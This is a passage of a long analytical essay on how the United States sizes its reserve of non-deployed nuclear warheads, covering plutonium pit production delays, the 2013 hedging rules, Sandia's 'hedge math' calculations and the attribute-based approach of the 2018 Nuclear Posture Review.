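The stockpile shrank anyway. In 2004, after a joint study, the two departments recommended cutting it by more than 40 percent by 2012, and Bush approved. Later analysis lowered the planned total again, to a quarter of the stockpile's size at the end of the Cold War. The government had not restored its factories by then, so the cut came from a new judgment about how many warheads it needed. Officials were right that a country without factories needs some reserve, but they had evidently been keeping more warheads than they needed for that purpose.

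### How long a factory would take to replace a failed type

The 2008 paper calculates when the United States could finish replacing its whole stockpile if it began that year. Replacing 3,500 warheads would take until 2066 at 80 pits a year, or until 2051 at 125. These dates include the slow years while production builds up. Once a plant rated at 80 pits a year is in full operation, each additional 1,000 warheads in the stockpile adds 14 years, because the departments assumed that the plant would reach only 90 percent of its rated output, or 72 pits a year. At that rate, a type with 400 deployed warheads would take about five and a half years to replace if the plant made nothing else.

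Before the plant could start production, designers would have to find the cause of the defect, choose a remedy and certify it. Even an exact copy of the old warhead would not avoid this work. The Livermore scientists explained that suppliers close, materials change from batch to batch, and no written specification covers everything the original workers knew. They gave the example of the W68, a remanufactured submarine warhead whose yield was lower than experienced designers had predicted, for reasons those designers could not explain.

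The number of warheads a country must store against the failure of one type follows from these delays:

*stored warheads = N − p × (T − L)*

Here *N* is the number of deployed warheads of that type, *p* is the number the factory can build each year, *L* is the years before the first one is ready, and *T* is the longest the government will wait for a full force. If *T* is no longer than *L*, the factory contributes nothing and the country must store all *N*. If the formula gives a negative number, the country needs no reserve against that failure.

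Suppose that 400 warheads fail, the factory can build 72 a year, and the first replacement takes four years. If the government requires a full force within five years, the factory has one year to build 72 warheads, and the other 328 must come from storage. If the government can wait ten years, the factory can build 432 and the country doesn't need to store any, though part of its force would be missing for most of a decade. In 2008 Los Alamos was making about ten pits a year, and at that rate a ten-year wait would have reduced the number of stored warheads needed by only 60. To restore the force quickly, shortening the preparation matters as much as enlarging the plant.

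The delay is much shorter if the pit is sound. If an adhesive failed, for instance, workers could open the warheads, replace the faulty part and return them to service. At the 2001 rate of 350 a year, they could repair 400 in a little over a year once they had a remedy. The country needs new pits only if the old ones are faulty or it wants more warheads, and even then it might reuse pits from dismantled weapons. Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), an opinion article opposing new production, claims that more than 15,000 pits are stored at the Pantex Plant and that over 5,000 of them would be suitable for a strategic reserve. A stored pit could be used sooner than a new one but not as soon as a stored warhead, and designers would still have to certify it in whatever warhead it went into.

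### Boyd's comparison

In *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, Dallas Boyd (2014) compared stored warheads and production capacity as forms of insurance, and found that officials had never properly defined a responsive infrastructure. Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), was one of the few who gave numbers, in Senate testimony in 2004. The table compares his targets with the evidence Boyd collected.

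| Task | Brooks's target | Boyd's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a problem in the stockpile | 1 year | Probably longer, since crews must service warheads at scattered bases |
| Adapt an existing warhead | 18 months | Nearly 2 years for the B61-11 bomb in the 1990s, when the factories were in better condition |
| Design and produce a new warhead | 3–4 years | 11 years to certify the first replacement pit for an existing warhead, the W88 |
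| Prepare an underground test | 18 months | 2–3 years |

The next pit would probably take less time than the W88 pit's eleven years, because Los Alamos was relearning work that Rocky Flats had done. But even if the factories had met Brooks's targets, they would have been slow compared with the period from 1945 to 1992, when the United States introduced a new warhead type about every nine months.

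Boyd doubted that any factory could build warheads fast enough to respond to events. Germany and the Soviet Union went from a nonaggression pact to total war in less than two years, and the Cuban missile crisis developed within weeks. Intelligence agencies would also disagree about whether a rival was expanding its arsenal, and the president would have to decide whether to start an expensive program on uncertain evidence. If production began during a period of tension, the rival might respond in kind and leave both countries less safe.

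Most of this also applies to stored warheads, which take too long to ready for a sudden crisis. According to a Defense Department handbook cited by Boyd, some inactive warheads would need 6 to 24 months to become ready and others 24 to 60 months. Loading them during a crisis could provoke a rival, just as building new ones could. A reserve has an advantage in the years between a crisis and a long arms race, when stored warheads could be on missiles before a factory had finished its first replacement.

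Boyd's argument about cost is harder to answer. The nuclear plants already had to refurbish deployed warheads, dismantle retired ones and support work against nuclear terrorism. Emergency capacity would draw on the same specialists and money, and Boyd thought the condition of the deployed warheads should come first. He concluded that turning the factories into a substitute for the reserve would probably be costly, infeasible and possibly destabilizing. He left open whether some mixture of stored warheads and production capacity would work better than a large reserve.

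### Pit production in late 2026

The United States has still not recovered the production capacity that was supposed to make stored warheads unnecessary. The NNSA aims to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*, which summarizes an inspector general's report. The opponents' article in Common Dreams gives 2030 as the deadline.

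In October 2024, Los Alamos made the first stockpile-quality pit of the new series, for the W87-1 warhead. According to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, later said it had exceeded all its objectives but would not say exactly how many pits it had made. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee considering the 2027 budget that production had "just begun." Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* gives the goal as 100 pits during the Trump administration, which is not much more than one year's output at the target rate.

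The Savannah River plant has yet to make any plutonium pits. The NNSA (2021) estimated that the project would cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. In October 2026 it set the budget for the main building alone at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). The Energy Department approved the budget and schedule on October 15 and authorized full construction, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had earlier reported a target of September 2035 for completing the building, according to the construction magazine ENR.

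If that date holds, the United States will depend on Los Alamos for new pits until at least 2035. At its full target of 30 pits a year, Los Alamos would take more than 13 years to replace 400 warheads. Its output is already committed to the W87-1, so an emergency order would have to interrupt that program, which makes the plant a poor substitute for a reserve regardless of its rated capacity.

Work on secondaries is also late. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that combined cost overruns on the NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays from 9 years to 30. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 account for most of both increases, according to GAO. The government is still replacing the plant's aging uranium operations almost 25 years after the Defense Department called for restoring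 production there.

### Whether a factory is a reserve by another name

If a factory can replace stored warheads, a rival has reason to count it as a stockpile. Disarmament advocates had long relied on this equivalence. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell, whom Boyd quotes, imagined a world without finished weapons in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Pentagon officials relied on it too in the 2001 review, hoping that the ability to "surge production" would discourage other countries from competing. Clinton had applied the same logic to Russia in 1998, when he sought the closure of some of its warhead assembly plants. Boyd therefore expected rivals to find it odd that the United States called faster warhead production a step toward disarmament, and thought they might demand to inspect the factories.

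The reply is that a plant gives other countries more time to react than stored warheads do. A plant making 80 pits a year without interruption would need 24 years to make enough for as many warheads as the United States now has in reserve, whereas crews could load several hundred stored warheads within a few years. A plant is also large and hard to hide. Any country that keeps nuclear weapons will eventually have to replace their pits, so building a plant is weaker evidence of a plan to rearm than keeping warheads for empty places on missiles. The Defense and Energy Departments noted that the capacity they planned was less than a tenth of what the United States had during the Cold War. Boyd, too, accepted that adding warheads to a large arsenal over several years would be less alarming than starting from none.

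This reply works for a small plant, but a small plant can replace only a small part of the reserve. Suppose 400 warheads failed and had to be replaced within five years. With none in storage and four years needed for preparation, a plant would have to build all 400 in the fifth year. At that rate, it could match the present reserve in about five years of production, and a rival would have good reason to treat the plant itself as a reserve.

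## The 2010 review and 2013 guidance: one reserve sized for technical failure

The Obama administration inherited the plan to replace stored warheads with factories and kept it as a long-term goal in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. In passages that Anna Péczeli quotes in her essay for the Federation of American Scientists, officials acknowledged that the non-deployed stockpile "currently includes more warheads than required" and wrote that investment in the laboratories and factories could allow "major reductions." Until then, the United States would keep the ability to upload some warheads in response to a technical problem or "a fundamental deterioration of the security environment."

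Both rationales for the reserve therefore remained, and the Defense Department again gave no number for either. But officials could hardly call the stockpile larger than required without a way to calculate the requirement. Three years later they published rules for that calculation, but not the result.

### The rules of June 2013

On June 19, 2013, Obama announced new guidance for planning the use of nuclear weapons. The guidance itself is secret, but the Pentagon sent Congress a nine-page summary. Kristensen, in *Falling Short of Prague*, gave the administration credit for publishing more about its guidance than any of its predecessors. The summary set out three rules for the reserve:

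- The military should store enough warheads to make up for the failure of "any single weapon type or delivery system at a time."
- Replacements should come from the same leg as the failed weapons. If the stockpile does not allow that, the military should load extra warheads on another leg.
- The same stored warheads would also be available for upload if the geopolitical situation worsened.

Replacement within the same leg is preferred because the legs behave differently in a war. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, and its missiles arrive within about half an hour. A bomber takes hours, but it can turn back. If a defect disabled the warheads on submarines, extra bombs on aircraft would restore the number of working warheads but not their protection against a surprise attack. Aaron Miles, then a fellow at the Livermore laboratory, explains in *Implementing the Hedge Strategy in the 2018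 Nuclear Posture Review* (2019) that replacement within a leg makes it less likely that one failure would leave the military unable to carry out the president's war plans.

### Why technical failure now set the number

The imaginary country with 300 missiles needed 300 spare warheads against a type failure and 600 for a full upload. If it kept a separate stock for each danger, it would store 900. If it expected only one danger at a time, it could store 600, the larger number, and use that stock for either. Under the 2013 rules it would store 300, the number for technical failure, and upload as many of those 300 as it needed if relations with a rival worsened.

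Kristensen found the wording of the Pentagon's summary a little unclear, but read it to mean that the reserve no longer had to contain two categories of warheads, only one. This reversed the priorities of the 1990s, when most of the reserve was meant to enlarge the force and a smaller part to replace failed weapons.

Miles objected that the administration had declared a reserve sized for technical failure sufficient for geopolitical needs "without reference to any supporting analysis." The objection is fair, because the two needs have different causes and would require reserves of the same size only by chance, so the claim needed checking. As worded, the Pentagon's claim was almost impossible to dispute, since any reserve gives the United States some ability to upload warheads. An analysis would have had to show that this ability was large enough.

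A single stock also cannot serve both purposes at once. After crews upload the reserve, it no longer insures against a defect, and the larger deployed force needs more insurance than the old one did. The Pentagon's rules cover a type that fails in a calm period or a collapse in relations while every warhead works, but not a defect that appears during an arms race.

The best defense of the rule comes from another Pentagon document, a report to Congress on Russia's strategic forces that Kristensen cites. Officials concluded that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage "by any plausible expansion of its strategic nuclear forces." They found that even a surprise attack by a Russian force well above the New START limits would have had little or no effect on the American ability to retaliate. If that is right, the United States had no pressing need to match a Russian buildup, and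 a technical reserve would have been more than enough. But the same finding weakens the case for holding any warheads for geopolitical reasons, and Kristensen argued that the government could retire many of them much sooner than it planned. The finding covered only Russia and only whether enough American weapons would survive an attack, and a president might want a larger force for other reasons.

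Miles also pointed out that the administration had planned for faults in American weapons but not explicitly for breakthroughs by an adversary. Strategic Air Command's planners had considered one such breakthrough in 1991, satellites that could find submarines under water. The administration's reserve may have covered that case anyway, because a reserve that could replace every warhead on the Trident missile after a fault in the missile could also replace them after the submarines became easy to find. It would be much less useful against a breakthrough in missile defense, which could weaken the land-based and submarine missiles together.

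### The smallest reserve that covers a failed type

In December 2014, two analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, calculated the numbers implied by the Pentagon's rules. Their paper, *Hedge Math* (Lafleur and Roesler, 2014), starts from the requirements to keep as few weapons as possible and to store enough to replace any one type that failed. A 2016 article from the same project, also titled *Hedge math*, calls the rules "an important and objective set of criteria" for comparing future reserves.

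Suppose the United States deploys *N* warheads of three types, with *x* of type 1, *y* of type 2 and *z* of type 3. It stores *a*, *b* and *c* warheads of the same three types. If type 1 fails, its *a* stored warheads have the same defect and are useless, so the stored warheads of types 2 and 3 must replace all *x* that were lost. The same reasoning for each type gives three conditions:

*b + c ≥ x*

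*a + c ≥ y*

*a + b ≥ z*

Each of *a*, *b* and *c* appears in two of the conditions, so adding all three gives:

*2 × (a + b + c) ≥ x + y + z = N*

The total reserve must therefore be at least *N*/2, or 775 under the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The reserve can be smaller than the deployed force because only one type fails at a time. A stored warhead of type 3 can replace one of type 1 or type 2, whichever type turns out to be defective.

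To reach this minimum, the country stores *N*/2 − *x* warheads of type 1, *N*/2 − *y* of type 2 and *N*/2 − *z* of type 3. None of these numbers can be negative, so the method works only if no type makes up more than half of the deployed force. If one does, the reserve must be as large as the deployed number of that type. The table shows the minimum reserve for three possible forces of 1,550 warheads. The first two follow examples by Lafleur and Roesler.

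| Deployed (types 1, 2, 3) | One smallest reserve (types 1, 2, 3) | Total stored |
|---|---|---|
| 517, 517, 516 | 258, 258, 259 | 775 |
| 388, 387, 775 | 387, 388, 0 | 775 |
| 1,000, 300, 250 | 0, 500, 500 | 1,000 |

The most common type needs the fewest stored copies, unlike ordinary spares, where a garage with many cars of one model stocks more parts for that model.

### More than three types

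Lafleur and Roesler stop at three types, but their reasoning extends to any number. Suppose there are *k* types and *H* stored warheads in all. Whichever type fails, the stored warheads of the other types must be at least as numerous as the deployed ones that were lost. Adding up these conditions counts each stored warhead *k* − 1 times, once for every type except its own:

*(k − 1) × H ≥ N*, so *H ≥ N / (k − 1)*

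For 1,550 deployed warheads, this gives a minimum of 1,550 stored warheads with two types, 775 with three, 517 with four and 388 with five. Adding the third type saves 775 stored warheads, but adding the fifth saves only 129. Each new type also needs its own designers, parts and inspections, so adding types stops being worthwhile after the first few.

These minimums again require a fairly even mixture, because the reserve must be at least as large as the most numerous type, however many other types there are. The Natural Resources Defense Council projected that the force planned in 1994 would have about 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, including 1,280 W76s on submarines. Bombers would have carried about 1,350 weapons in total, so no other type could have been much more numerous than the W76. Insuring against the failure of any one type would therefore have justified little more than a third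 of the 3,500 reserve warheads that the council counted.

### Replacing warheads within a leg

The calculation so far allows one leg to make up for another. If type 3 is on submarines and fails, the Air Force can load more warheads on its land-based missiles, which restores the total even though the submarines have fewer working weapons. The Pentagon preferred not to rely on one leg to make up for another, but Lafleur and Roesler show that this may be unavoidable.

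They consider two legs, the first with warhead types 1 and 2 and the second with only type 3. If type 1 or type 2 fails, crews can replace it with the other. But if type 3 fails, no reserve of any size will help, because no other warhead fits the second leg. The country needs either a second type for that leg or an "adaptable" warhead that fits the missiles of both legs.

Suppose type 2 is adaptable. It is then the only possible replacement for both type 1 and type 3, so the country must store as many type 2 warheads as it deploys of type 1 or type 3, whichever is more numerous. If type 2 itself fails, only type 1 can replace it. With equal numbers of each type deployed, the country stores *N*/3 of type 2 and *N*/3 of type 1, which is 67 percent of the deployed force, or 1,033 warheads for a deployed force of 1,550.

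Making type 3 adaptable as well does not reduce this figure for a balanced force. Type 3 can now help to replace type 2, but type 2 is still the only replacement for type 3. The country must store *N*/3 warheads of type 2 in case type 3 fails, and *N*/3 of types 1 and 3 combined in case type 2 fails. No warhead can count toward both. The minimum returns to 50 percent only when all three types are adaptable, so that any type can replace any other.

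| Rule for replacing a failed type | Share of a balanced force | Stored for 1,550 deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Any leg may make up the loss | 50% | 775 |
| Same leg, no adaptable types | impossible | – |
| Same leg, one adaptable type | 67% | 1,033 |
| Same leg, two adaptable types | 67% | 1,033 |
| Same leg, three adaptable types | 50% | 775 |

A country with only one or two adaptable types can still reach 50 percent if it deploys an uneven mixture. With one adaptable type, it must deploy equal numbers of the two ordinary types and keep all the adaptable warheads in storage. With two adaptable types, the ordinary type must make up half of the deployed force, and the reserve must consist only of adaptable warheads.

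The United States was never quite in the impossible position, because it has two warhead types on each of its missile legs, the W78 and W87 on land and the W76 and W88 at sea. But of the arrangements that work, having two types on a leg requires the largest reserve. There must be enough spares of each type to replace every deployed warhead of the other, so the reserve must be as large as the leg itself. With about 400 warheads now on land-based missiles and 970 on submarines, the United States would need 1,370 in storage for the missiles alone, and they would have to be of the right types. To replace the 1,280 W76s in the 1994 plan with the other submarine warhead, the Navy would have needed 1,280 spare W88s. It planned to deploy only 400 W88s, and the United States had stopped making warheads. The Pentagon allowed replacement from another leg for cases like this.

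Adaptable warheads were official policy at the time, under the name "interoperable warheads." According to Péczeli, the Energy Department's "3+2" plan would have given the United States three interoperable types for its land-based and submarine missiles and two types for its bombers. Officials said this could permit a smaller reserve. For missiles, the plan matches the last row of the table. With three interoperable types in equal numbers, the same 1,370 deployed warheads would need 685 in storage, half as many as the existing types require under same-leg replacement.

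The saving depends on that comparison. Lafleur and Roesler conclude that adaptable warheads can at best match the minimum reserve needed when one leg can make up for another, which the Pentagon already permitted as a fallback. With four types in an even mixture, that minimum would be a third of the missile force, or about 457 warheads. Three interoperable types would raise it to half, because there would be fewer designs to fall back on. The real mixture is uneven, so 457 is too low for the actual force. The strongest argument for interoperable warheads was that they would keep each leg at full strength after a failure. It was much less certain that they would reduce the number in storage.

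### What the minimum leaves out

Lafleur and Roesler list four assumptions: one stored warhead replaces one failed warhead, whatever their explosive power; warheads may fail, but missiles and bombers do not; the country stores only types that it also deploys; and warheads that are not adaptable can go only on their own leg of the triad. Three more assumptions are implicit in the equations: launchers have room for the replacements, crews can ready them in time, and only one type fails.

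The last of these greatly affects the size of the reserve. If any two of three types could fail together, the stored warheads of each type would have to replace both of the others. The minimum would rise from *N*/2 to 2*N*, or from 775 warheads to 3,100. Planning for the failure of one type "at a time", as the Pentagon put it, keeps the reserve to a manageable size, but it is reasonable only if defects in different types are independent and rare. How rare they are has to be judged from the historical record.

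The most serious omission is delivery systems, which the Pentagon's rule covers. If the Trident II missile failed, the roughly 970 warheads on submarines would be unusable even though they still worked. They do not fit the Minuteman or the bombers, so the United States would need 970 spares that do. About 800 warheads are available for the Minuteman force and 400 of those are already deployed, which leaves 400. Bombers would have to carry the other 570. The failure of a missile could therefore require a larger reserve than the failure of a warhead type, as well as unused space on the Minuteman missiles and bombers.

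### A spreadsheet for planners

Sandia later built a tool for more complicated cases. In *HedgeHOGS* ("Hedge Highly Optimized Guidance-based Sizing"), Reynolds, Steinfeldt and colleagues (2017) describe a Microsoft Excel program that finds the smallest reserve for as many as 98 warhead types. The user enters the number of deployed warheads of each type and which types can replace which. The program then uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a total subject to conditions like the three above. As a check, the team reproduced the 50 and 67 percent results for balanced forces.

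Several options relax the assumptions of the simple model:

- The user can weight warheads by explosive power, so that ten 5-kiloton weapons are needed to replace one of 50 kilotons.
- The user can cap the number of stored warheads of a type, for instance at the number the factories once built.
- The user can require a minimum number of high-yield warheads in the reserve.
- The user can specify that certain types fail together because they share a part.

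A component shared between warhead types can undo the benefit of having more types. Suppose a balanced force has three types, and types 1 and 2 contain the same faulty component. The reserve then needs enough type 3 warheads to replace both, which is two-thirds of *N*, and enough of types 1 and 2 to replace type 3, which is another third. The minimum reserve doubles from *N*/2 to *N*, as if there were only two types. An analyst could use the same option to represent a missile failure, by making every warhead on that missile fail together.

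Reynolds and colleagues caution that their answer is a theoretical minimum, and that any practical constraint they left out could raise it but not lower it. The program reports just one mixture of stored warheads, though many others may give the same total. The numbers in their published examples are fictitious, but analysts with the right clearances could enter the real ones. The distribution list shows that three copies went to the Pentagon's policy office, including one to Miles, but not whether anyone there used the program.

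### Why the real reserve is not comparable

The actual reserve was far larger than the theoretical minimum. According to Péczeli, the United States had roughly 1,900 deployed strategic warheads in about 2014, with another 2,200 in reserve along with 300 shorter-range weapons. For 1,900 deployed warheads of three types, the model gives a minimum reserve of 950. The other 1,250 strategic warheads in reserve were not necessarily surplus.

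Part of the difference arises because the real reserve included warheads that the laboratories would use up in routine inspections and some that the government planned to retire. Policy also added to the difference by requiring the reserve to cover missile failures and to keep replacements in the same leg where possible. For a leg with two warhead types, same-leg replacement requires one stored warhead for every deployed one.

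The mix of warhead types also mattered. The reserve consisted largely of whatever had come off missiles, so the government could hold far more warheads than the minimum and still have too few of the types it needed. To check whether it did, an outsider would need to know how many warheads of each type were deployed and stored, and the government does not publish those numbers.

### Whether the reserve would shrink

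The Pentagon said that its "alternative approach to hedging" would let it meet its requirements with fewer non-deployed warheads. Kristensen was not sure whether the change was "cosmetic" or would lead to real reductions. He expected any reductions to take a long time because they seemed to depend on new warhead factories and interoperable warheads, both slow and costly programs. Construction of the factories was already behind schedule and over budget. The interoperable warheads would combine tested nuclear components in untested ways, so, as with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the military would want to keep the old warheads until it trusted the new ones.

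He also doubted that the technical danger was as great as the policy implied. The laboratories had certified the stockpile for two decades without nuclear tests, and their inspection methods had improved. He thought changing the warheads was the most likely way to lose confidence in them. That is a good reason to avoid unnecessary redesign. But the laboratories' record supports a smaller reserve better than it supports having none, because a defect could still appear as the warheads age, and the United States would then lose a whole type.

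The 2013 guidance offered a way to test officials' claim that the reserve was sized for technical failure. Obama had concluded that the United States could safely deploy up to a third fewer strategic warheads than New START allowed, a cut of about 500 that he hoped to negotiate with Russia. Kristensen expected the removed warheads to go into the reserve, which was already larger than the deployed force, and he thought Moscow would see the reserve's growth as destabilizing. But a smaller deployed force needs a smaller reserve against technical failure. In the three-type model, a cut from 1,550 deployed warheads to 1,050 lowers the minimum reserve from 775 to 525. The United States would have needed 250 fewer stored warheads just as it added 500 to storage. If technical failure determined the size of the reserve, the government would have had no reason to keep the additional warheads.

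The test never took place, because Washington and Moscow did not negotiate the cut. Péczeli argued that Obama could reduce the reserve without Russia. The Senate had insisted that any further arms reduction agreement be a treaty, but a unilateral cut in stored warheads would not be an agreement, and Congress had not explicitly forbidden such a cut. She thought it might save a few hundred million dollars and reassure Russia, though it would anger Congress. Under the Energy Department's plan, however, the technical reserve would not begin to shrink until the mid-2030s.

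The United States shrank the reserve before it had the factories that were supposed to make that possible. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that the reserve fell from around 2,500 warheads in about 2014 to 1,930 in early 2026, a drop of 23 percent, while the number of deployed warheads fell by 16 percent. The United States still has more warheads in reserve than it deploys.

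## The 2018 and 2022 reviews: from numbers to capabilities

Under the 2013 rules, planners had to replace a failed warhead type with an equal number of other warheads. In February 2018 the Trump administration gave them a goal that is harder to measure. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* stated that if a technical or geopolitical problem threatened part of the force, reserve planning would give priority to "specific force attributes," such as the ability to survive a first strike.

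The Department of Defense also made hedging, the reserve's purpose, one of four roles for nuclear weapons. The other three were deterring attack, assuring allies, and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. It described the hedging role as a "capacity to hedge against an uncertain future." Every administration since 1994 had kept a reserve, but Miles points out that none had made hedging one of the purposes of nuclear weapons.

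### Four kinds of risk

The Obama administration recognized geopolitical, technological and operational uncertainty. The Trump administration defined each more fully and added programmatic risk, meaning problems with the government's own plans to maintain and replace its weapons. The table lists the Department of Defense's definition of each risk and what stored warheads could do about it.

| Risk | What officials included | What stored warheads could do |
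|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | New adversaries, larger enemy arsenals, changes in enemy strategy, new alliances, further spread of nuclear weapons | Enlarge the deployed force |
| Technological | Breakdown of part of the American force, or an enemy breakthrough | Replace a failed type; help less if the enemy can stop whatever replaces it |
| Operational | Fewer deployed weapons available than planned, gaps in intelligence about targets | Make up for missing weapons, but not for missing intelligence |
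| Programmatic | Late maintenance, old systems wearing out early, shortages of special nuclear materials | Add weapons to the launchers that still work |

Programmatic risk was new because the United States was about to replace its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at roughly the same time, and officials saw no room for delay. If a new missile were late and the old one wore out, its warheads might still work but have nothing to carry them. The department expected bombers to fill part of such a gap, since they have room for more cruise missiles. A shortage of materials would be harder to cover from storage, because a lack of tritium, for example, would weaken the reserve along with the deployed force.

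Programmatic risk should shrink once the new systems are in service, but geopolitical risk, as the department defined it, has no point at which it should do so, which was also the weakness of the 2001 rationale.

Officials planned to make trouble less likely by inspecting warheads for early signs of defects, negotiating verifiable agreements and persuading rivals that they could not win an arms race. If trouble still came, the government could either build new weapons quickly or use stored ones. The factories were still in poor condition, so the department chose "sustaining a reserve nuclear stockpile of non-deployed weapons." This 2018 argument repeated the one made in 2001. The passage gives no number of warheads.

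### Five attributes

The department named five attributes that the reserve should help preserve:

- **Survivability:** an enemy cannot destroy the weapons before the United States uses them.
- **Penetration:** the weapons can get past enemy defenses.
- **Prompt response:** they can reach their targets quickly.
- **Visibility:** the United States can move or display them as a warning.
- **Range of yields:** some of them have small explosions.

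Elsewhere in the same document, officials listed ten attributes of the whole nuclear force, including accuracy and a variety of flight paths. Miles thought the additional ones mostly followed from the five. A variety of flight paths, for example, is one way of getting past defenses.

Miles described the change as a move from preserving numbers to preserving attributes. The department itself wrote only that attributes would have priority, and it still wanted enough stored warheads to upload. It had not explained how planners should decide whether a force preserved its attributes well enough. Miles proposed a method for deciding this in his 2019 paper.

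### How Miles tested a force

Miles first recorded which attributes each weapon provides. His list included two weapons proposed in the 2018 review: a Trident submarine missile with a low-yield warhead, and a nuclear cruise missile launched from ships or submarines.

| Weapon | Warhead | Survivable | Penetrating | Prompt | Visible | Low yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | W78, W87 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
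| Submarine missile | W76, W88 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Bomber with cruise missiles | W80 | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Stealth bomber with gravity bombs | B61, B83 | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Low-yield submarine missile | W76 | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Sea-launched cruise missile | W80 (assumed) | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |

Miles did not count the low-yield submarine-launched missile as survivable, although the submarine carrying it is very hard to find. To count as survivable, a weapon had to be able to contribute to a large-scale retaliation, and the Navy would have just a few of these missiles.

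Some attributes are useful only together. If half the force could survive an attack but not get past defenses, and the other half could get past defenses but not survive, an enemy could shoot down the first half and destroy the second on the ground. Five attributes make ten pairs, and Miles considered seven of them necessary. The other three were survivable and low-yield, survivable and visible, and prompt and visible. He thought a weapon used as a signal could even benefit from being slow, because a president can recall a bomber. But he thought a credible signal required a weapon that was visible, penetrating and low-yield.

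He then listed events that could take attributes away and sorted them by his own judgment of how likely they were.

| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| One warhead type fails | A type of missile, submarine or aircraft fails |
| An enemy builds a limited missile defense | An enemy builds a defense against large missile attacks |
| An enemy learns to detect stealth aircraft | An enemy learns to detect stealthy cruise missiles |
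| An enemy learns to hit bombers from as far away as they launch cruise missiles | An enemy learns to find missile submarines at sea |
| An enemy learns to detect the current air-launched cruise missile | Russia and China form a military alliance |
| Russia breaks out of New START | Two "more likely" events happen together |

Miles rated a warhead type as more likely to fail than a missile because the United States tests its missiles more fully than its warheads. A defect in a warhead could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

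A force passed his test if it met three criteria:

- No "more likely" event, and no failure of a missile, submarine or aircraft type, should remove an attribute or a necessary combination.
- No event on either list should threaten the ability to retaliate after a first strike. An enemy should have to solve at least two hard problems to do that.
- For everything else, an enemy should not have several different ways of deliberately removing an attribute.

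The Obama administration's plan for the force met the criteria for single events and for retaliation, except that it had no prompt low-yield weapon to preserve. But an enemy could defeat every low-yield weapon in the plan in two ways. It could learn to detect stealthy cruise missiles, which Miles assumed would let it detect stealth bombers too. Or it could detect stealth bombers and hit the older bombers before they launched their cruise missiles. The sea-launched missile would survive the second approach because it does not depend on aircraft.

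The low-yield Trident filled the gap in prompt weapons, but no other weapon in the force could do the same job. A failure of the W76 or a limited missile defense would eliminate that capability, so even the 2018 plan did not fully meet Miles's standard for "more likely" events.

Miles acknowledged that every step involved judgment and that others could choose different criteria. His support for the two new weapons depends heavily on how much he values low-yield options. *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a Federation of American Scientists overview that shares its title with the official document, objects that firing a low-yield Trident would expose the submarine and its other warheads to attack. It adds that an enemy might not recognize the strike as limited, even after the warhead exploded. If these objections are right, a force without this weapon has lost little, and the gap Miles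 found is not a strong reason to add it.

### If the W80 failed

Unlike a count of warheads, Miles's method shows which missiles would be useless if one type of warhead failed. The W80, for example, arms the air-launched cruise missile, and Miles assumed that the sea-launched cruise missile would carry it too, so a W80 failure would make both useless.

Stealth bombers could still drop gravity bombs, which have low-yield settings. The bombers can get through air defenses and are easy to display, so the president could fly one to an ally's airfield as a warning and carry out the threat if necessary. The United States would lose this combination of low yield, penetration and visibility only if something else went wrong at the same time, such as an enemy learning to detect stealth aircraft.

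Without gravity bombs, which some people had urged the Obama administration to give up, a failure of the W80 alone would leave the Trident, hidden on a submarine at sea, as the only low-yield weapon. Miles noted that the United States could reduce this danger by putting a different warhead on the sea-launched missile, perhaps one based on the B61.

A planner counting warheads could reach a different answer. Suppose the bombers have 200 W80s and 100 gravity bombs, and the W80 fails. Loading 200 reserve W76s onto submarines would restore the total of 300, but it would add neither visibility nor low-yield options. The 100 bombs already provide both, so a planner might not need any stored warheads to preserve these attributes. The attribute rule allows fewer types of replacement but requires far fewer warheads.

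Miles's test is therefore more useful for deciding which weapons the United States should keep than how many it should store. His table does not separate deployed warheads from reserve ones. He wrote that he had left out most questions about numbers, which he considered only in requiring that enough weapons survive for a large retaliation.

The test is most useful for planning against enemy breakthroughs, which the 2013 rules did not cover explicitly. If an enemy had a defense that could stop a large missile attack, the insurance would come from deploying different kinds of weapons, because uploading more missile warheads might not help but bombers with cruise missiles would still get through. Miles found that without the planned new cruise missile, the Obama administration's force failed all three of his criteria, including the one meant to protect the ability to retaliate.

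### Why a hostile turn made no difference

Miles tested two geopolitical events, Russian breakout from New START and a military alliance between Russia and China. Neither had a clear effect on any attribute or combination, so he left both out of his results. He had criticized the Obama administration for offering no analysis, but he thought the lack of a clear effect seemed to support its view that technical failure does more than geopolitical change to determine the reserve's requirements.

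Miles's attributes mostly describe what kinds of weapons the United States has, while a Russian buildup or a Russian alliance with China would change how many weapons it faces. If Russia deployed another thousand warheads, it would be no better at finding submarines at sea, and American missiles would be just as fast. An alliance with China would give the United States more to deter without disabling any of its weapons. Miles's method could reflect either change only if it threatened the United States' ability to retaliate on a large scale.

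The finding is therefore good evidence that a hostile turn would not disable the American force, but it cannot settle whether a president would want a larger one. Miles recognized this limit, noting that the Obama and Trump administrations both preferred to keep rough numerical parity with Russia's deployed strategic force, even where a difference might do no serious harm to survivability or any other attribute. He suggested that later studies add a sixth attribute, such as room for upload or spare capacity in the warhead factories.

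Adding room for upload as a sixth attribute would make the number of warheads matter again, because planners would have to estimate how many Russia might add and how closely the United States needed to match them. If Russia could add 500 and the president insisted on parity, the United States would need 500 warheads to upload, whatever their other attributes.

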